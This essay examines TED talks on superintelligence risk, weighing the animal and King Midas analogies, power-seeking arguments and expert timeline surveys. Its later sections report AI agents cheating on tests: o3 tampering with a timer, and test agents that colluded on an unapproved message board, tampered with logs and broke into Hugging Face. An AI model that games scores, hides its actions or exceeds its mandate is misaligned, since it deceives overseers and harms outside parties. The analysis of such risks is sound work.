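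So far, 5,720 people have signed the principles. The AI researcher Toby Walsh called them "just a start" (Future of Life Institute, 2017). A resolution in the California legislature included all of them, according to LegiScan, but nobody had the job of enforcing them. Under one principle, which Tegmark left out of the talk, developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. By 2025 his institute was complaining that the leading companies openly described themselves as "racing".

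Tegmark hoped that AI researchers would succeed in getting autonomous weapons banned, as biologists and chemists had with biological and chemical weapons. He later told Wiblin and Harris that he thought this was urgent because autonomous drones could become very cheap. If a drone cost as much as an iPhone, a few hundred million dollars would buy a million of them, and one person could kill a million people without needing any soldiers to obey.

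Governments have not agreed on a ban on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected. The conference instead adopted a mandate to work on a text that "may not carry any legal obligations", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Ziegler (2026) also reported that the diplomats couldn't agree to negotiate a binding ban, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

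### Four destinations

Tegmark wanted people to imagine good futures so that they could plan for them. When students come to him for career advice, he asks what future excites them. A student who could only list cancer, murder and being run over by a bus would have no career plan, and he thought humanity was in the same position. He described four futures that AI might lead to.

In one scenario, people build a superintelligence and keep it under control "like an enslaved god", cut off from the internet and producing wealth for its owners. Tegmark worried that it might escape, that enslaving a superior mind might be wrong, and that the owners would have more power than anyone should. The worry about the owners' power applies even if the confinement works perfectly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their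 smartest few models, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

Some of Tegmark's colleagues would accept human extinction if the AIs that replaced us were worthy descendants, like children. Some people still take this view seriously. The Trajectory's *The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI* is part of a podcast about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Tegmark asked how anyone would know that the successors had our best values and weren't "unconscious zombies". He also asked whether people who don't want to go extinct should have a say, which is a sufficient objection by itself.

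Tegmark rejected low technology as "suicide from a cosmic perspective", since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe us out. But asteroids as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so waiting another century for AGI adds a risk from them of about one in a million. People also don't need AGI to deal with asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. His argument is a good reason to keep developing technology over the coming millennia, but almost no reason to hurry.

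The remaining option was "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AGI that is not enslaved but treats people well because its values match theirs. Tegmark then asked the audience whether they wanted a future that was left-wing or right-wing, pious or hedonistic, full of forests or full of computers. With friendly AI, he said, "we could simply build all of these societies" and let people choose where to live.

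Abundance would settle many disputes about money, and people who want to live differently could live apart. But many political beliefs are about how other people live. Someone who thinks that eating animals is murder won't be content to move to a vegetarian society while the killing continues next door. Children don't choose the society they grow up in, so somebody has to decide what a religious society may teach them and at what age they may leave. Some groups also claim the same place, such as Jerusalem, and abundance can't produce another one.

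A world of many societies also needs rules about invasion, emigration and the treatment of minorities, and something strong enough to enforce them. In Tegmark's picture, the friendly AI would presumably do this, which makes it a world government. Its constitution would be liberal, because it puts individual choice above tradition and collective duty. Many people would like that, but it is still a political position. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* raises the same difficulty about the principles, asking how to balance the conflicting values of competing humans. It warns that without transparency the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities.

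Getting there is also a problem, because whoever controls superintelligence could take over the world and build one society and none of the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the risk of such a takeover as a separate challenge from the risk of a takeover by AI.

### What the public wanted

Tegmark told the audience that his institute had run an opinion poll, and that "most people actually want us to build superintelligence". The respondents were visitors to the institute's website who chose to take a survey that accompanied his book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866. The sample wasn't random, so its size doesn't make it representative. People who seek out a survey about superintelligence are probably keener on it than most people.

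The question's wording was fairly balanced. Respondents read that everything we love about civilisation is arguably the product of intelligence, then that some people worry the machines would end up controlling us. But they were asked only whether they wanted superintelligent AI, not when or on what conditions.

A much better survey of Americans from June 2018, the month TED released the talk, had different results. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 31 percent of 2,000 respondents supported developing machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and 27 percent opposed it. The rest were neutral or didn't know. Even these machines, which are a lower bar than superintelligence, didn't get majority support, and more respondents expected the technology to be harmful than good.

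Seven years later, the institute used a poll to argue for the opposite policy. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 106,000 people have signed, including Russell, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

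The Future of Life Institute published the poll as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 2,000 American adults who took part first read short explanations of the terms. Sixty-four percent wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely, or never to build it. Five percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95 percent includes every other answer, even from people with no opinion.

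The two polls don't show that the public changed its mind. Someone who wants superintelligence to exist one day, but also wants developers to wait until it is safe, would have counted as a supporter in 2017 and as one of the 64 percent in 2025. The later poll is better evidence of American opinion, but by then the institute was campaigning for the policy in the poll question.

### The missing destination

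Tegmark later changed his mind. When he returned to TED in 2023, he said that things had gone even worse than he had warned in 2018, according to Video Highlight. That March his institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. In November 2024 he told a conference in Lisbon that AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He now wanted "tool AI", meaning systems that solve particular problems and stay under human control.

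Tool AI wasn't among the four destinations in his talk. He had gone straight from rejecting low technology to friendly AGI, although better medicines and asteroid defences may need only good tools. His new position includes that middle option. It also fits what he told Wiblin and Harris about black boxes. If safety engineering requires understanding the machine, and nobody understands it, an engineer should not launch it.

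The proposal needs a boundary between a tool and something more. Developers have an incentive to cross it, because a system that can do every job is worth more than one that can do only one. Tallinn said in his Future of Life Institute interview that AI was still mostly a tool but might become very difficult to control once advanced enough. The 2025 statement sets the boundary at systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training, so a company could cross that boundary before knowing it had.

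## What do the stories of apes, ants, rhinos and King Midas prove?

All four speakers compared people with animals that live, or died out, at the mercy of a cleverer species. Two of them also used the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

| Speaker | Animal | What happened to it | King Midas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | Chimpanzees | People came to control their fate | Yes |
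| Harris, 2016 | Ants | Builders kill them when they are in the way | No |
| Russell, 2017 | Gorillas | Their ancestors gave rise to humans, who now endanger them | Yes |
| Tegmark, 2018 | West African black rhino | People drove it to extinction | No |

Bostrom had already used gorillas as an example in his 2014 book. When the Oxford Martin School announced a talk on the book, it repeated his point that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

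The animal stories show what can happen to a weaker party when a stronger one has other goals. The Midas story illustrates why a machine that people built might have goals that differ from theirs. Harris used only the ants, which is one reason his talk lacked an argument that the machine's goals would diverge from ours.

### The species comparison

Written out in full, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

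1. People control the fate of other animals because people are more intelligent.
2. People harm animals without hating them, when it serves some other purpose.
3. Machines may become more intelligent than people.
4. People may therefore fare under machines as animals have fared under people.

The argument is hard to dispute as a warning that this could happen, but it holds as a prediction only if machines would resemble people in the ways that made people dangerous to animals.

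Each animal also supports a slightly different conclusion. Bostrom used chimpanzees to illustrate dependence. He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet what happens to Kanzi "and his pals" is mostly up to humans. This is the most cautious of the four versions. A dependent animal can be treated well, as many dogs are, but it can't choose who looks after it.

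Harris added the idea that harm can come from indifference. People step over ants on the pavement, he said, but when ants get in the way of a new building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes the same point about pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave a species.

Russell's version, which he called "the gorilla problem", added the mistake of creating one's own successor. He showed gorillas meeting to discuss whether their ancestors had been wise to produce something smarter than themselves, and deciding that it was a terrible idea. In his 2019 book, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he wrote that gorillas have essentially "no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

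Tegmark's rhino added extinction, which people brought about without being "a bunch of evil rhinoceros haters".

The rhino example fits the argument less well than the ant example. Poachers killed rhinos for their horns, whereas a superintelligence would probably have little use for human bodies. If it harmed people, it would more likely do so because they occupied land, used electricity or might interfere with its plans.

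Harris's ant example has a different weakness. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive today, and a builder who destroys a nest doesn't threaten ants in general. The comparison implies human extinction only if the building site covers the planet.

### How far it holds

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith called the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He does take the danger seriously. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

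He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A gap in intelligence is evidently not enough to give one species control over another. A single human without tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People had brains like ours for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they could not have decided whether gorillas survived. They lacked accumulated knowledge and large populations. Bostrom's other example, the Neanderthals, is even less clear, since their brains were about as large as ours.

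This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence alone brings power, but it is less reassuring about machines than about animals. Carlsmith noted that artificial agents can also form groups and invent technology. Today's language models also start with much of human culture, learned from their training text. And a company can run many thousands of copies of one model, while a population of apes needs generations to grow.

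The largest difference is that no animal designed us, whereas engineers choose a model's training data, test the model and change it when they dislike the result. Chimpanzees and Russell's gorillas had no such control over human evolution. Their ancestors and ours were the same animals, which split into separate lines without anyone deciding it.

How much this helps depends on how well engineers can steer. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Carlsmith found the parallel between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering", because both shape an agent by rewarding its results, without specifying its goals directly. The dog may be a closer comparison than the gorilla, because people bred a predator into an animal that mostly wants to please them. Some dogs still bite, but people can tolerate these failures because they are much cleverer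 than dogs. A superintelligence would be much cleverer than people.

People also protect some animals, including the ones in Russell's story. A 1981 survey found about 250 mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. By 2016, after decades of work by rangers and vets, there were 604. Harris also mentioned that people sometimes take pains not to harm ants. So the record of how a more intelligent species treats others is mixed and doesn't support a confident prediction of extinction. But the gorillas recovered because enough people cared about them. A machine would need to care about people in the same way, and being intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will.

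### Does intelligence bring ambition?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection to the species comparison, first published in 2015 in reply to the same Edge question that Anderson and Bostrom answered. A longer version appeared in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. Humans want to dominate rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them those wants along with the ability to reason. Engineers design machines, so a machine could be brilliant and have no such wants. On this view, worrying that it will enslave us is like worrying that jet planes will carry off cattle because they fly better than eagles.

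Bostrom agrees with Pinker's premise that intelligence is separate from goals, which amounts to his own orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect a machine to seek power. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody can count on a machine to have any good goals.

The reply to Pinker is that a machine may seek power without being ambitious. In *AI*, a set of lecture slides, Russell wrote that continuing to exist and acquiring more resources improve the odds of achieving any primary goal, which is the reasoning behind his coffee robot. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) answered a magazine article that relied on Pinker, and borrowed the researcher Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target.

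The reply rebuts Pinker's explanation of where a desire for power would come from, since a competitive ancestry is clearly not the only route. But it doesn't establish that machines will take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that defenders of instrumental convergence move too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he wrote, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people would like a pay rise but very few would like to rule the world, and an agent may likewise want some power but not nearly enough to disempower humanity.

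The disagreement depends on how much a machine would gain from more power. A little kindness is enough when the gain is small, but much less reassuring when it is large. Suppose a machine has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task with the computers it has, and a 99 percent chance if it also seizes a hospital's. If it cares only about the task, it takes them. If it also counts the harm to patients as a loss worth a tenth of the task, it gains 9 points by taking them and loses 10, so it leaves them alone. But if its chance without the hospital's computers is only 10 percent, it gains 89 points by taking them, and the same concern for the patients no longer stops it.

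Tarsney (2025) reached a similar conclusion more formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might predict little, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A laboratory is more useful than a television station to a machine that wants to cure a disease, but less useful to one that wants to win an election. He concluded that the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The four speakers had this kind of agent in mind, but no system in use in 2018 fit that description.

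So what the animal stories prove depends a good deal on how much a machine would care about people. The Midas story is meant to explain how a machine could come to care too little.

### The wish and the machine

Midas got exactly what he asked for, but his wish left out other things he wanted, such as food. In Bostrom's telling, his daughter and his food turn to gold, and in Russell's, he dies "in misery and starvation".

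Russell cited King Midas alongside Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. When Wiener wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a program could already beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody buys. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games and wins "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing the country's survival. The legends he cited were about wishes other than the golden touch. In one, a father uses a magic monkey's paw to wish for £200, and gets it as compensation when a machine kills his son.

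On stage, Russell quoted Wiener's conclusion that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", but left out the condition before it. Wiener was talking about a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. The factory owner would be fine if he checked his warehouse in the first week. Midas is fine too in Ovid's version of the legend, because he begs the god to take the gift back and washes it off in a river. A badly chosen goal becomes a disaster only when nobody can correct it in time, so the Midas story has to be combined with the argument about off switches.

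A simple example can show why a nearly right goal would do so much damage. Suppose a village has 100 hectares to divide between wheat and woodland. Bread takes flour and firewood, so let the benefit to the village be the hectares of wheat multiplied by the hectares of woodland. The villagers begin with 20 hectares of wheat and ask a machine for more wheat.

| Wheat | Woodland | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
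| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that can clear only 30 hectares of trees helps the village, but one that can clear all 80 leaves it with a huge amount of flour and no way to bake it. The machine's greater ability causes the harm, since the instruction is the same in both cases.

Bostrom's example of smiling follows this pattern. A weak AI with the goal of making people smile does useful or amusing things. A superintelligence with the same goal takes control of the world and sticks electrodes into people's facial muscles "to cause constant, beaming grins". Smiles are a good sign of happiness only while nobody is powerful enough to produce them another way. In his mathematics example, people actually want the problem solved, but the goal doesn't limit how the machine solves it, so the machine turns the planet into a computer. Bostrom called both "cartoon examples"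 and didn't expect things to go wrong in these particular ways.

The arithmetic also helps with a dispute about how closely a machine's goals must match ours. Harris said that the slightest divergence could destroy us. To explain why, Torres pointed out that dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. Thorstad replied, in effect, that a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't put anyone in danger.

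Both kinds of error exist, and the village example illustrates the difference. Suppose the machine values wheat and woodland but gives wheat a little too much weight, so that it maximises *w*^1.1 × *f*, where *w* is wheat and *f* is woodland. It plants about 52 hectares of wheat, and the village loses roughly a quarter of 1 percent of the possible benefit. If the goal leaves out woodland, the village loses all of it. Harris's claim is therefore too strong as he stated it. A divergence is dangerous when the goal omits something people can't do without, or gives it so little weight that the effect is the same.

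Someone who writes a machine's goals by hand will almost certainly leave something out. Torres gave the example of telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, without telling it to avoid making the passenger sick or hitting pedestrians. It is much less clear whether a machine that learns its goals from people would make the same kind of mistake.

### Knowing what people meant

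Pinker thinks the Midas scenarios refute themselves because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He considers working out a speaker's intentions part of intelligence, and says only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by hoisting the head waiter over its head. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that such scenarios neglect the norms and institutions that also keep a technology in check.

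He is surely right about understanding, since it would be odd if a superintelligence couldn't work out that Midas wanted to eat. But Bostrom's electrode example doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. The machine may know that people would hate the electrodes and use them anyway because its goal is to make people smile.

Pinker's two objections conflict here. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, then understanding what people want is not the same as wanting it for them. Tegmark distinguished understanding goals from adopting them in his talk. Intelligence helps a machine understand human goals, but whether it adopts and retains them depends on its training.

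Pinker could answer that engineers will build machines to do what people mean. That is close to Russell's own proposal, in which a machine treats a request as evidence of what someone wants, not as the final word. In an interview with Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Russell said such a robot would ask the king, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" It might then suggest a magic word, so that Midas could choose which objects to turn into gold. It is an open question whether the training methods that companies actually use produce a machine like that.

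Language models have settled part of this. They learn human concepts from text and rarely take a request as literally as a genie would. In an example from Russell's 2019 book, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused, though nobody had written a rule against giving people tumours, and replied that the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad also argued that the standard examples of machines learning the wrong goal come from much simpler systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

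This is strong evidence against the idea of a literal-minded genie, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has a task and a score, because a system that understood the right answer and didn't care about it could give the same reply. Finding out requires observing how models behave when they have a task and a score.

In June 2025, METR reported that o3, then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model, had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, instead of making a program run faster, it tampered with the timer. When METR asked the model whether this kind of solution was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. OpenAI's boat-racing program of 2016 had also collected points instead of winning, but that program had no concept of a race, whereas o3 could describe the purpose of its task and still pursued the score.

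A much larger case followed in July 2026, when some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had been using an unapproved message board.

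About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the full report, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. At least one agent worked out that another was probably uploading malicious files and decided not to get involved.

It is hard to see this as a misunderstanding, because an agent that believed its cheats were legitimate solutions would have little reason to interfere with the logs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* charts such incidents by how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond what the user wanted and by what it did to hide it. Such an agent is more like a pupil who understands what the exam is for and steals the marking scheme than like the genie in the legend, who does not knowingly go beyond what the wisher wanted or hide what he did.

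The episode also bears on the animal stories. In 2018 Pinker could write that no program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory. The agents of 2026 made a small move of that kind, and they seem to have done it for a score, without the rivalry that he thought such behaviour would require. They also pooled what they learned, and the critics of raw intelligence whom Carlsmith discusses say such sharing is part of what made humans powerful. But OpenAI had set these agents to work on hacking, so breaking into things was closer to their assignment than it would be for most AI systems. About 500 of the agents on the message board took no part in the attack, and the harm was far less than the speakers feared.

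The case is a problem for Pinker's confidence in testing. He expected engineers to test a machine before giving it any power, and OpenAI was doing that when the agents interfered with the test itself. But investigators found out what had happened from records the agents had failed to erase, and published their findings within seven weeks.

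## Did AI researchers share the speakers' view of the timing?

When the talks came out, many AI researchers thought superintelligence was a real danger but too far away for anyone to do much about. Three of the speakers responded to this view. Bostrom cited a survey of experts whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. Harris argued that distance in time was no reason to relax. Tegmark said that the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AGI to take hundreds of years, while Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, was trying to build it much sooner. He added that most AI researchers shared Hassabis's optimism.

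### Where 2040 came from

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, contacted about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". These are the median answers:

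| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

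On stage, Bostrom called the respondents "some of the world's leading A.I. experts", which fits the 29 most-cited authors much better than the rest. The largest group had attended AGI conferences that he and Müller had hosted or organised, and people who go to such conferences usually think AGI is achievable. Their answers lowered the overall median to 2040, so 2050 was the better figure for leading researchers.

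People who find the idea silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to fill it in and called it "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show whether skeptics were less likely to respond.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put the same question to a more typical sample of researchers. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Walsh also asked readers of The Conversation, a news website, and their median was 2039. Bostrom's overall figure of 2040 was therefore closer to the median for these non-specialists than to that of either expert group.

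The survey also fits badly with Bostrom's picture of AI passing the village idiot and overtaking Ed Witten "a few moments later". Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level. The most-cited authors' median answer was 5 percent, rising to 50 percent within thirty years. Bostrom told the audience when respondents expected human-level AI, but not how slowly they expected it to advance from there.

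Some listeners confused the two milestones. Peter Haas, summarising Bostrom's talk for the Future of Life Institute, gave 2040 or 2050 as the date for superintelligence.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also doubted Bostrom's sample. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*:

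| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5 percent of the answers.

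Stuart Russell was one of those who chose "more than 25 years", and he was certainly worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited authors they surveyed saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That also stretches the data a little, since someone can choose "more than 25 years" without being sure that superintelligence will ever arrive.

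The two surveys agree quite well on dates. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance of following within another thirty years. Anyone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, which meant after 2041.

Etzioni's question also didn't record how likely each fellow thought an early arrival was. Suppose one fellow sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041 and a 60 percent chance by 2080, while another is certain that it won't come before 2200. Both would choose the same answer, but the first has a much better reason to want safety research now.

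A quarter of Etzioni's fellows answered "never" when asked about superintelligence, while only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50 percent. Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, which explains some of the gap. The rest may come from people like Dreyfus, who wouldn't answer Bostrom's questionnaire but might have answered a single question from their own professional association.

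Etzioni later apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't entirely dismiss the danger, and Inverse quoted him as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. Harris could have accepted that timescale, but the two men disagreed about whether a danger so far off called for action now.

### One question, two answers

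Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2022 and 2023, and compared the results with a similar survey from 2016. They asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The dates are those by which the respondents' combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance:

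| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the date given for every job was always at least 69 years later than the date for every task, and Grace and colleagues couldn't say why. Another change of wording had a large effect. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while people asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

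Tegmark's statement that most AI researchers expected AGI "within decades" was therefore right under one wording of the question and wrong under the other. In 2018 the average forecast date was 43 years away for every task and 118 years away for every occupation. Respondents also disagreed widely. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander noted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that several respondents in 2016 were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100.

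The early end of the forecast matters more than the middle for anyone deciding whether to prepare. In 2023, the researchers gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027. Few people would ignore a 10 percent chance of a flood within four years, even if the most likely date was decades later.

The researchers were also more worried than Etzioni's headline implied. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But they were more hopeful than Harris, who found it hard to see how AI wouldn't destroy us. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

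### The view from late 2026

It is too early to judge forecasts that gave even odds for 2040 or 2061, but some shorter forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, researchers expected machines to need nearly fifty years to do original high-level mathematics, but AI was doing it within ten. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI has since helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

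AI researchers have sometimes expected progress too early. For 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, they later changed their predictions to later dates. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

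Etzioni's own test supports the same conclusion. In 2020 he listed signs that would show AGI was getting close, including self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. Language models have since passed the limited language tests he had in mind. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though only within set areas.

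Forecasters still disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score such predictions, compared three of them:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI in a survey from April and May 2026. Its definition requires AI to beat the top 10 percent of specialists at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person.
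- The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, which could replace the programmers at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, put this in 2028.
- The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. Of the ten predictions in the previous year's report, it scored two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

The panel used a much stricter standard than "most human professions" or "a typical human", so its date doesn't mean that Bostrom's milestone is still 24 years away. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

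In a March 2025 AAAI survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. They may be right about scaling, but researchers also keep changing the approaches.

Bostrom's dates have held up well so far. If anything, 2050 now looks late for a machine that can do most desk jobs as well as a typical person, though manual jobs may take longer. The estimate of "hundreds of years" that Tegmark attributed to Brooks is very hard to defend.

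### Fifty years' notice

Harris's argument doesn't depend on any of these dates. In his TED talk, he complained that researchers reassure people by saying superintelligence is 50 or 100 years off, which he called "a total non sequitur". He quoted one researcher, whom he didn't name, as saying that worrying about AI safety "is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". This was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Harris replied that we have "no idea how long it will take us" to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely.

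Harris borrowed an analogy from Russell. If an alien civilisation sent the message "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready," nobody would wait 49 years to start preparing.

If superintelligence is *T* years away and making it safe takes *S* years, the work has to begin within *T* − *S* years. If *T* is 50 and *S* is 10, people can wait 40 years, but if *S* is 60, they are already ten years late. Ng's reassurance holds only if *S* is small, which he had no way of knowing. But the deadline also depends on *T*, so Harris was wrong to treat *T* as irrelevant.

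Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, had made the argument more carefully in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI *later* than AI scientists did. They wanted safety research to start anyway, because they thought making such AI safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. That estimate was also a guess, but the debate should be about how long the safety work would take.

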